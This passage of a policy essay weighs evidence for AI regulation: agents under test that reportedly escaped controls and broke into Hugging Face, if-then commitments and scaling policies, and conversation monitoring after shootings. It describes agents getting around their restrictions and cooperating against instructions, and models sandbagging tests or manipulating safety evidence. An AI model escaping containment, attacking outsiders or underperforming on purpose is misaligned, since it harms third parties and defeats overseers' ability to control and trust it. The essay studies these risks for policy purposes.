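The figure of 80 also cannot be converted into a rate, because the complaint's opening allegations do not include the number of tests OpenAI ran. The experiments behind the July attack alone involved tens of thousands of agents. The opening allegations omit how serious each incident was, which matters because 80 brief escapes that staff stopped immediately would justify less intervention than a few incidents like the one in July.

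### Which claims became specific

Before 2026, the claim that AI agents might escape their developers' controls and harm outsiders was mostly an inference, with some laboratory support. Now there is a documented sequence of events, with named models, dates and a victim. The incidents also showed that agents can cooperate against their instructions without anyone telling them to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. Under the *Ethyl* standard, a regulator would have ample evidence to require companies to use secure test environments and closely monitor their own agents. The evidence might also meet the Benzene standard, at least for the risk of further break-ins.

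The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will permanently escape human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the investigators' report does not describe them as seeking lasting independence. The attack declined when many of their runs ended. However, the general argument about loss of control depends only on a model getting around whatever obstructs an ordinary goal, which these agents did. The model need not want freedom for its own sake. The incidents should therefore raise estimates of the risk somewhat, but they do not show how a break-in would grow into a catastrophe. They provide almost no evidence about whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon.

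They also lend little support to the three intrusive measures. No member of the public misused a chatbot in these cases, so reading users' conversations would not have prevented them. An identity check on whoever was using the computers would have shown that the user was OpenAI or Anthropic. The most capable model in the July attack was one that OpenAI had not yet released, so a halt on its release would not have prevented the test.

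## If-then commitments: agreeing in advance what evidence will count

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what to do if a model turns out to have a particular capability. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model shows a stated capability, the developer will delay it until stated safeguards are in place. SB 53 leaves developers to decide which test results should have consequences. An if-then commitment settles this before the developer has a finished product and a release date to defend.

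Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

### A weapons adviser, step by step

The example begins with the threat that AI could help more people make chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of those want to. An expert could perhaps coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that did this equally well would make the same help available to anyone with access to the model. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it unlikely that any model was this capable yet, and he treats the threat as a hypothesis to test.

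The tripwire is the capability that triggers the commitment. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. He imagines a person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

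Developers then need a test. Ideally they would ask ordinary people to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes:

- Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless microbe.
- A human expert can play the part of a future model, which shows where advice helps most and supplies questions for automated tests.
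- Most often, testers simply ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

The question tests are deliberately easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them probably can't give useful advice on building one. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

A model that reaches the tripwire needs safeguards that reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice from it and make terrorists highly unlikely to obtain its weights (its internal parameters). Anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so protecting the chatbot achieves little if the weights are easy to steal. To test the protection against misuse, a developer can have a "red team" attack the model and accept the protection only if the team fails.

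If the developer cannot provide both safeguards, it may not release the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky says, this probably means pausing development once tests show a model getting close to the tripwire.

Under an if-then commitment, a general argument about biological weapons is enough to make a developer write tests and plan safeguards, which burden nobody outside the company. The developer withholds a model only on the basis of that model's test results. People who think the dangerous capability is decades away can therefore accept the commitment because they expect it to require only testing, and people who expect the capability next year can accept it because they expect it to lead to strong safeguards soon.

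People making if-then commitments still have to agree on which abstract threats deserve a tripwire. Karnofsky proposed six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), and every tripwire on such a list depends on someone's general argument for including it.

If-then commitments suit deployment halts best, because developers can test a model before release but cannot test the public. Such commitments could still limit the other two intrusive measures. For example, a company might promise to scan conversations for weapons planning only on models that have reached the tripwire. The scanning would cover every user of those models, including harmless users, but it would at least depend on evidence about the model.

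### How companies adopted the idea

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than safeguards. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), repeated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

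The Carnegie Endowment paper describes an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its grade down to medium or below, and could develop it further only if its grade was high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" but at first let the company choose the safeguards case by case.

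Both companies have revised their frameworks since. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its two lower grades. Under that revision, a model graded high needs adequate safeguards before release, and one graded critical needs them during development too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation and extended its framework to models that might resist correction or shutdown. METR compared twelve companies' policies in March 2025 and listed their common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards for release and conditions for halting.

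The policies also take rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its own adoption of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Karnofsky had recommended such "escape clauses" so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. But with an escape clause, whether a company takes the promised precautions depends on its rivals as well as on what its model can do.

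### Claude Opus 4 and the risk that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. The tripwire for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers said that it differed in kind from any model they had tried.

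In one of the tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, according to *Claude 4*, a summary of the published results.

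The model thus multiplied scores by about 2.5, and Anthropic had treated anything up to 2.8 as acceptable. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). With so few participants, the result could not show that the model's actual effect was within the acceptable range.

Other evidence was just as mixed. As quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic reported that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. The testers also saw the model make critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

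Anthropic released the model to the public with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate AI models that check what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They block some harmless questions by mistake, though vetted organisations can apply for exemptions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits make the model harder to steal because a thief would have to copy an enormous file.

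### Is "cannot rule out" a specific trigger?

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the higher level of protection applied to any model that had reached the threshold and any model that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. If a company ran no tests, every model it built would meet the second condition. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, and ignorance alone can trigger the higher level.

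Anthropic had some evidence of risk beyond its own uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time as Opus 4, had multiplied scores in the same trial by only 1.7, and Anthropic concluded that it did not come near the threshold. The tests therefore distinguished between two models that the same company had built at the same time, which no general argument about AI and biology could have done. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also described the mechanism in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He was worried that a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, could make a much more destructive weapon. Anthropic thus knew the model and the mechanism, but not the attacker, the date or the likelihood. The Council had much the same kind of evidence when it banned virginiamycin, and the court in *Pfizer*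 accepted that evidence.

The trigger has become less specific since then. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic (2026), which announced the third version of its policy, explained that the company could no longer argue strongly that a given model was low-risk, but that passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Once every new frontier model passes every quick test, "cannot rule out" applies to all of them, and the reason for the safeguards is again an abstract risk.

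This matters less for safeguards like these than it would for a halt. The public can still use the model, so little is lost if it turns out to be harmless, and a fairly low probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguards. If Anthropic had instead withheld Opus 4 on the same evidence, every user would have lost the model because of a trial whose result fell within the acceptable range.

The safeguards were supposed to be provisional. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. It never got the evidence to conclude that, and its current policy is to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are.

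### What version 3 changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026, no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those alone.

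Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment of "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when people would most want a developer to be careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but nobody could show that it had broken this statement of intent.

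In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If the company decides to go ahead with a model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and national action on safety in the United States had barely begun. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights as "currently not possible".

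Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the safeguards the old promise required in that time without pausing, possibly for years. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

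He also argues that a company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. If the company pauses in this "grey zone", he expects others to think it is raising a false alarm, while less careful rivals catch up. Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards supports his description of the evidence. More than nine months after switching them on, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

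Karnofsky's account of the pressure suggests that under any strict if-then commitment, the greater the burden a positive result places on a company, the more reason its staff have to find the result negative. Version 3 removes most of that burden, which should make honest reporting easier. The other solution is for outsiders to interpret the tests. Version 3 moves only slightly towards that, because it requires outside review only when the trust asks for it or when the public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

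### How early the tripwire must come

A tripwire set exactly at the dangerous level would trigger too late, because developers test only at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Suppose that capability doubles every four months, tests run every six months and safeguards take nine months to build. In the worst case, the developer's models pass the tripwire just after a test. The developer discovers this six months later and finishes the safeguards nine months after that. In those 15 months, capability doubles 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 times, reaching 2^3.75, or about 13, times its level at the tripwire. If the developer keeps releasing better models throughout, the tripwire has to be set at about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level.

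In general, if *t* is the time between tests, *s* the time needed to build the safeguards and *d* the time in which capability doubles, the tripwire must be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of:

2^((*t* + *s*) ÷ *d*)

The table gives this factor for several schedules, with capability still doubling every four months.

| Time between tests | Safeguards already built | Safeguards take 9 months |
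|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | 1 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 13 |

Having safeguards ready matters far more than testing twice as often. A firm promise to pause has the same effect as ready safeguards, because capability stops rising while the developer builds the safeguards. So a company that tests every six months and drops its promise to pause needs to set its tripwire nearly five times lower to be equally safe.

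Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer. If capability doubles every four months, it grows sixfold in a little over ten months. The policy then required tests every three months, which would leave about seven months to build safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and moved to testing every six months. With the old buffer, the new schedule would have left about four months. The company said in the policy's changelog that frequent deadlines were crowding out better tests and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be.

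Nobody can calculate how far a model is from a dangerous capability, because that would require a scale on which capability doubles, and there is no such scale. A rise from 25 to 63 per cent on a planning exercise does not show how far a model is from being able to help with a real weapon. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests looking instead for simpler abilities that a model would need first. Similarly, METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, has "pre-hazard" thresholds that come before the hazardous ones.

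An early tripwire also has a drawback. A model at one-thirteenth of the dangerous level is harmless by definition, so restricting it burdens users because of models that do not exist yet. The longer the safeguards take to build, the more the decision depends on a forecast rather than on what the tested model can do.

### Moving the thresholds

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that in 2020 people might have agreed to pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

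The argument is good evidence that people get used to warnings, but a tripwire can also turn out to be badly chosen. Millions of people now use AI agents to write software, and some ability to act as an agent has not led to catastrophe. Anthropic revised one of its own tripwires for this kind of reason in October 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, at the level it had first chosen, would no longer require ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that makes such a change has learned something or is avoiding an expensive obligation.

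On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the threat came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a successful trick for bypassing the safeguards would allow this more easily than theft by an employee would. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change shortly before it had to meet the standard. About six weeks earlier, it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought the requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

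Karnofsky has long favoured publishing imperfect rules early and improving them, as he argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024). He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a rule is dishonourable. A commenter on his post about version 3 of Anthropic's policy objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others said that Anthropic's employees had told them the policy was binding. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change its policy on a whim.

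A year of internal argument makes a rule harder to change, but it protects the public only as long as people inside the company want to keep the rule. Revisions would be easier to trust if companies made them well before any model came near the threshold and if someone outside had to approve them. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, but by then it was already finding it hard to rule out having reached one of them, the threshold for automating AI research.

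### When the tests are wrong

Tests can understate a model's capability. The model may perform better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, and an attacker has months to find them. Anthropic (2026) records in the public history of its policy that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Tests can also overstate capability, for example when a model has memorised the answers.

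Better testing and a larger buffer deal with most of these errors. They help less if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding what it can do. For the most advanced systems, version 3 recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence about its own safety.

Companies also choose and grade their own tests, and a company that does not test for a capability is unlikely to find it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a controlled trial with human participants for Anthropic but none for six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. He wrote in 2024 that the state should regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves, and he hoped regulators could turn proven commitments into law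 after perhaps two years. SB 53 partly does this by requiring companies to follow their frameworks, but the companies still write those frameworks.

Tests can't detect some dangers in advance. Harm may build up through many small incidents, or come from a capability that nobody thought to test for. Sometimes running the test is itself dangerous, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers can guard against some of these dangers by applying safeguards during training and internal use as well as at release. Protecting a model's weights, for instance, also helps against threats that nobody has foreseen. But Karnofsky concedes that some of the most important loss-of-control risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced. If no test can detect a danger in time, the commitment is not triggered, and a government has to decide from the general argument whether to act.

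### A limit for every lab

Rivals could also make an if-then commitment together, by agreeing on a level of capability that none of them will pass without adequate safeguards. That would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its own promise, which was that a company pausing alone loses ground to less careful ones. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be to have third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. An agreement among the labs themselves would work only if each could check that the others were complying, and if the labs outside it were too far behind to take advantage.

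They would also need a way to measure how capable a model is, which is hard even for one company. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits in the July version that the threshold has been difficult to pin down. A much simpler yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then:

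perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and leaves little room for interpretation, unlike Anthropic's biology tests. But it is evidence of general ability, not of any particular danger. Like a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would restrict a model because better models are more likely to be dangerous in some way.

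Such a limit could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model a better programmer or hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could easily miss the skill at carrying out tasks that let the agents break into Hugging Face. It might still be useful for deciding when labs must run slower and more expensive tests for specific dangers. Any decision to halt a model would then depend on the results of those tests.

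## Monitoring conversations: scanning everyone, reporting a few

A company that wants to know whether any of its users is planning an attack has to look at what they write, because testing the model doesn't reveal what users intend. The company doesn't know which users to check, so it checks all of them.

### From a scan to a police report

In April 2026, OpenAI described a practice with four stages: an automated scan of all users, human review of flagged accounts, bans, and referral to the police. The reason for acting changes between the first stage and the last.

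When the scan runs, the company has no evidence about any particular user. It knows only that some people who plan violence use chatbots, an abstract risk of the kind that any service with enough users faces. The scanning software includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal files. OpenAI adds that a single message may look harmless while a pattern across several conversations does not. Looking for such patterns probably makes the scan more accurate but also more intrusive, because the software has to connect what a person writes today with what they wrote weeks ago.

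A flag gives reviewers some evidence about one account, but it is often weak, because a novelist and someone planning a murder may type the same sentence. To ban the user, reviewers only have to find that he broke the company's rules, which they can usually tell from the text. A referral depends on predicting what he will do offline. OpenAI therefore sends a limited number of cases to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. The risk is specific by this stage because it concerns an identified account and something its owner wrote.

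OpenAI may also contact people other than the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parent without sharing the conversation. In April it was preparing a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact. Relatives can do little to stop a determined killer, but they may help someone in a crisis more than a police officer would.

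The specific evidence about the few people reported exists only because the company first scanned everyone's conversations. This is the best argument for scanning, but it also troubled the judges in the German case about sleepers. They wanted facts pointing to an attack before the police searched everyone's records, whereas a private company doesn't need such facts to scan its users' conversations.

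### Violence, weapons and trends

The word "monitoring" covers systems that do quite different things. A scan for personal violence is meant to detect what a user intends. The messages may contain no dangerous knowledge, and refusing to answer them doesn't take away the user's means of attack, so only telling someone outside the company is likely to prevent one.

Misuse classifiers look for dangerous content instead. The ones Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 check whether an exchange would help someone make a biological weapon, and others check for help with cyberattacks. They can block an answer without anyone reading the conversation or determining whether the user is a terrorist or a student. With a false alarm, a harmless user loses one answer. An abstract risk is a reasonable ground for such a mild measure, especially when the possible harm is a pandemic.

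Companies sometimes investigate the people behind such exchanges. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted since the previous December in seven areas, including cyber operations, state surveillance, conventional weapons and biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the company banned the accounts in every case and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes the biological work as research that could have led to weapons. That is more specific than a general argument about AI and biology because real accounts were doing identifiable work, but "could have" leaves the researchers' intentions open.

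A third kind of system monitors users in aggregate. In December 2024 Anthropic described one called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar summaries together, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. A company could learn that questions about a certain pathogen had doubled without learning who asked them. This provides evidence about an abstract risk with little intrusion on privacy, and could help a company or a regulator decide whether more intrusive measures are worthwhile. The system can't catch a lone attacker, because one person never makes up a large enough group. Privacy also depends on the company following its own rules, since it still holds the original conversations.

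### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. The company banned the account but concluded that the messages did not meet its rule for reporting users to the police, which required a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others.

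On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). At least 25 other people were injured.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks later. On 26 February Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, to explain what had changed. OpenAI had relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who never stated a target, means or timing. Under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI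 discovered only after her name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to set up a direct contact for the Canadian police.

The attack came about eight months after the ban. If Van Rootselaar had not yet decided on it in June, no risk was imminent, and the leaders may have applied their rule correctly. In that case the fault was in the rule, under which a danger months away was no reason to call anyone. OpenAI's account from April 2026 still uses the words "imminent and credible", but the company says it would now report the same messages, so it must be reading "imminent" more loosely than before. In practice OpenAI has moved towards the German rule on impending danger, where facts about the person can be enough.

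O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the changes may have come before the killings. Her letter does not mention anyone reviewing old bans under the new criteria. Doing so would take little effort and add little intrusion, since reviewers have already read those conversations. A ban may stop a user from getting help with a plan, but it also cuts the company off from further evidence of the person's intentions, or sends the person to a new account that nobody connects with the old one.

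British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and it wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Attorney General Niki Sharma says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, it is hard for outsiders to judge how clear the warning was.

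It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have helped. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have led only to another visit. But the messages OpenAI had seen and the guns the police knew about would have looked more alarming together. The police may hold facts that a company lacks, which is a good reason for the company to refer a case before it is sure.

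### A diary entry in Florida

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she faced a felony charge by 30 September. The sheriff said users "are never truly anonymous", and the woman later said she used AI like a "diary".

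Her messages were much more specific than Van Rootselaar's seem to have been. They named a target and a weapon and lacked only a date. Few people would want a company to keep such messages to itself, even though she may never have meant them.

The criminal charge is harder to defend than the referral. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the Florida law covers written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. If only Anthropic's reviewers could see the messages, a private outburst may have become a crime only because the company was monitoring it. A court might well reject that reading. If it accepts it, people will have a reason to stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, including those whom the chatbot might have steered towards help.

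Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The journalist counted cases that became public, so the true number may be higher.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This standard is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property damage and does not require the harm to be imminent. It is also broader than Anthropic's standard for emergency police requests for data, which is a "danger of death or serious physical injury", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), quoting the technology site Tom's Hardware.

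The privacy policy states when Anthropic may report users, but not when it will. OpenAI has gone a little further by publishing the phrase "imminent and credible", but its April account does not give the structured criteria that its investigators use. Companies have some reason for secrecy, because a careful attacker could learn from a detailed list what to leave out. But a general threshold gives away very little, since knowing whether a company reports threats to property would not let anyone evade detection.

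### One attacker among a million users

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false flags when it looks for something very rare. The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. The scanner catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Reviewers read each flagged conversation and pass on 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

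| Stage | People planning violence | Harmless users | Planners as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| The scanner flags them | 990 | About 1.2 million | About 1 in 1,200 |
| Reviewers pass them on | 891 | About 12,000 | About 1 in 14 |

If the company reported everyone in the last row, about 93 per cent of its reports would be about harmless people. In general, let *b* be the share of users who are planning violence, *s* the share of planners whom the whole process reports, and *f* the share of harmless users whom it reports. The share of reports that are correct is:

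*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the share of correct reports depends far more on false alarms than on missed planners. Catching every planner would raise that share only from 6.9 to 7.7 per cent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 43 per cent.

One in 14 is still a very good lead. A person in the last row is about 83,000 times as likely to be planning violence as the average user, and most people would want the police to look into a 7 per cent chance of a murder. The harm to the other 13 depends on how the police respond. It is limited if an officer checks whether the person owns a gun, or knocks on the door and asks how things are, but it could be great if armed officers are sent to make an arrest. OpenAI says it weighs the distress an unnecessary police visit causes, but once it has made a referral, the police decide what kind of visit to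 make.

It also matters that, in the example, strangers read the conversations of 1.2 million people who had done nothing wrong. If each review took five minutes, these reviews would take about 100,000 hours a year, or some 50 full-time jobs. A large company could easily afford that, so cost will not limit human review.

The example is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the reviewers clear 99 per cent of the harmless users, but the harmless messages that the software flags are those that most resemble real threats, so people are likely to misjudge them too. A dozen employees at OpenAI could not agree about Van Rootselaar. Some planners also never mention their plans to a chatbot, or use a model that runs on their own computer, and better scanning will not find them.

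The proportions are much worse for catastrophic attacks. With ten users planning a biological attack in place of the 1,000, and the same error rates, the company would report about nine planners and 12,000 harmless people, or one planner in about 1,350. Police could not sensibly treat everyone on that list as a suspect. Blocking the dangerous answers would still make sense, because a wrongly blocked answer does little harm. So the risk with the largest stakes, which is also the most abstract, is a better reason to block answers with a classifier than to refer users to the police.

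### What the published figures count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) contain many figures on enforcement, but neither includes the most important one, the number of users whom the company reported to the police on its own initiative for threatening violence.

Both companies do count requests from governments. These start with the police, who usually have a suspect already and ask the company for data. OpenAI separates requests for account details, such as a name, from requests for conversations. Emergency requests are a third group, which OpenAI may answer without a court order or similar legal process if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The table gives the number of requests OpenAI received.

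| Period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first two kinds of request rose roughly elevenfold in eighteen months but remain rare for a service of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations and one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse the others, such as having no data on the person. Anthropic received no emergency requests in that period, according to Slashdot's source.

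A referral like the one in Florida appears in these figures only if the police follow up with a request of their own, so the emergency column is a very poor measure of how often chatbot companies alert the police.

Anthropic's figures on bans are also hard to interpret. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans, so about 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. But the total covers every kind of violation, even using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and most banned users never appealed, so the error rate for suspected violence could be much higher or lower. To estimate it, outsiders would need to know how many people the company referred to the police and what the police found. The companies may not know those findings themselves.

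### A duty to report or a duty to explain

After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. When the province filed its lawsuit, Sharma said that the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). The case for a common rule is that without one, executives decide in private whether to pass on a warning, each company can set a different threshold, and a company that values its reputation for privacy has a reason to stay silent.

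The law professor Michael Geist argues against a wider duty to report in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He points out that technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails and stored documents, so a duty that began with chatbots would be hard to confine to them. If the threshold for reporting is too low, users could face police investigations over private messages. He would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make. If those standards looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

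A duty to report would also lead reviewers to report more people if companies could be fined for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless user. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example became more cautious and passed on 95 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. They would report about 50 more planners and 48,000 more harmless people. Only 1.5 per cent of the reports would be correct, and the police would find it harder to pick out the serious ones. Legislators could reduce this effect by protecting companies that reasonably decided not to report, or by penalising careless reports as well as missed ones.

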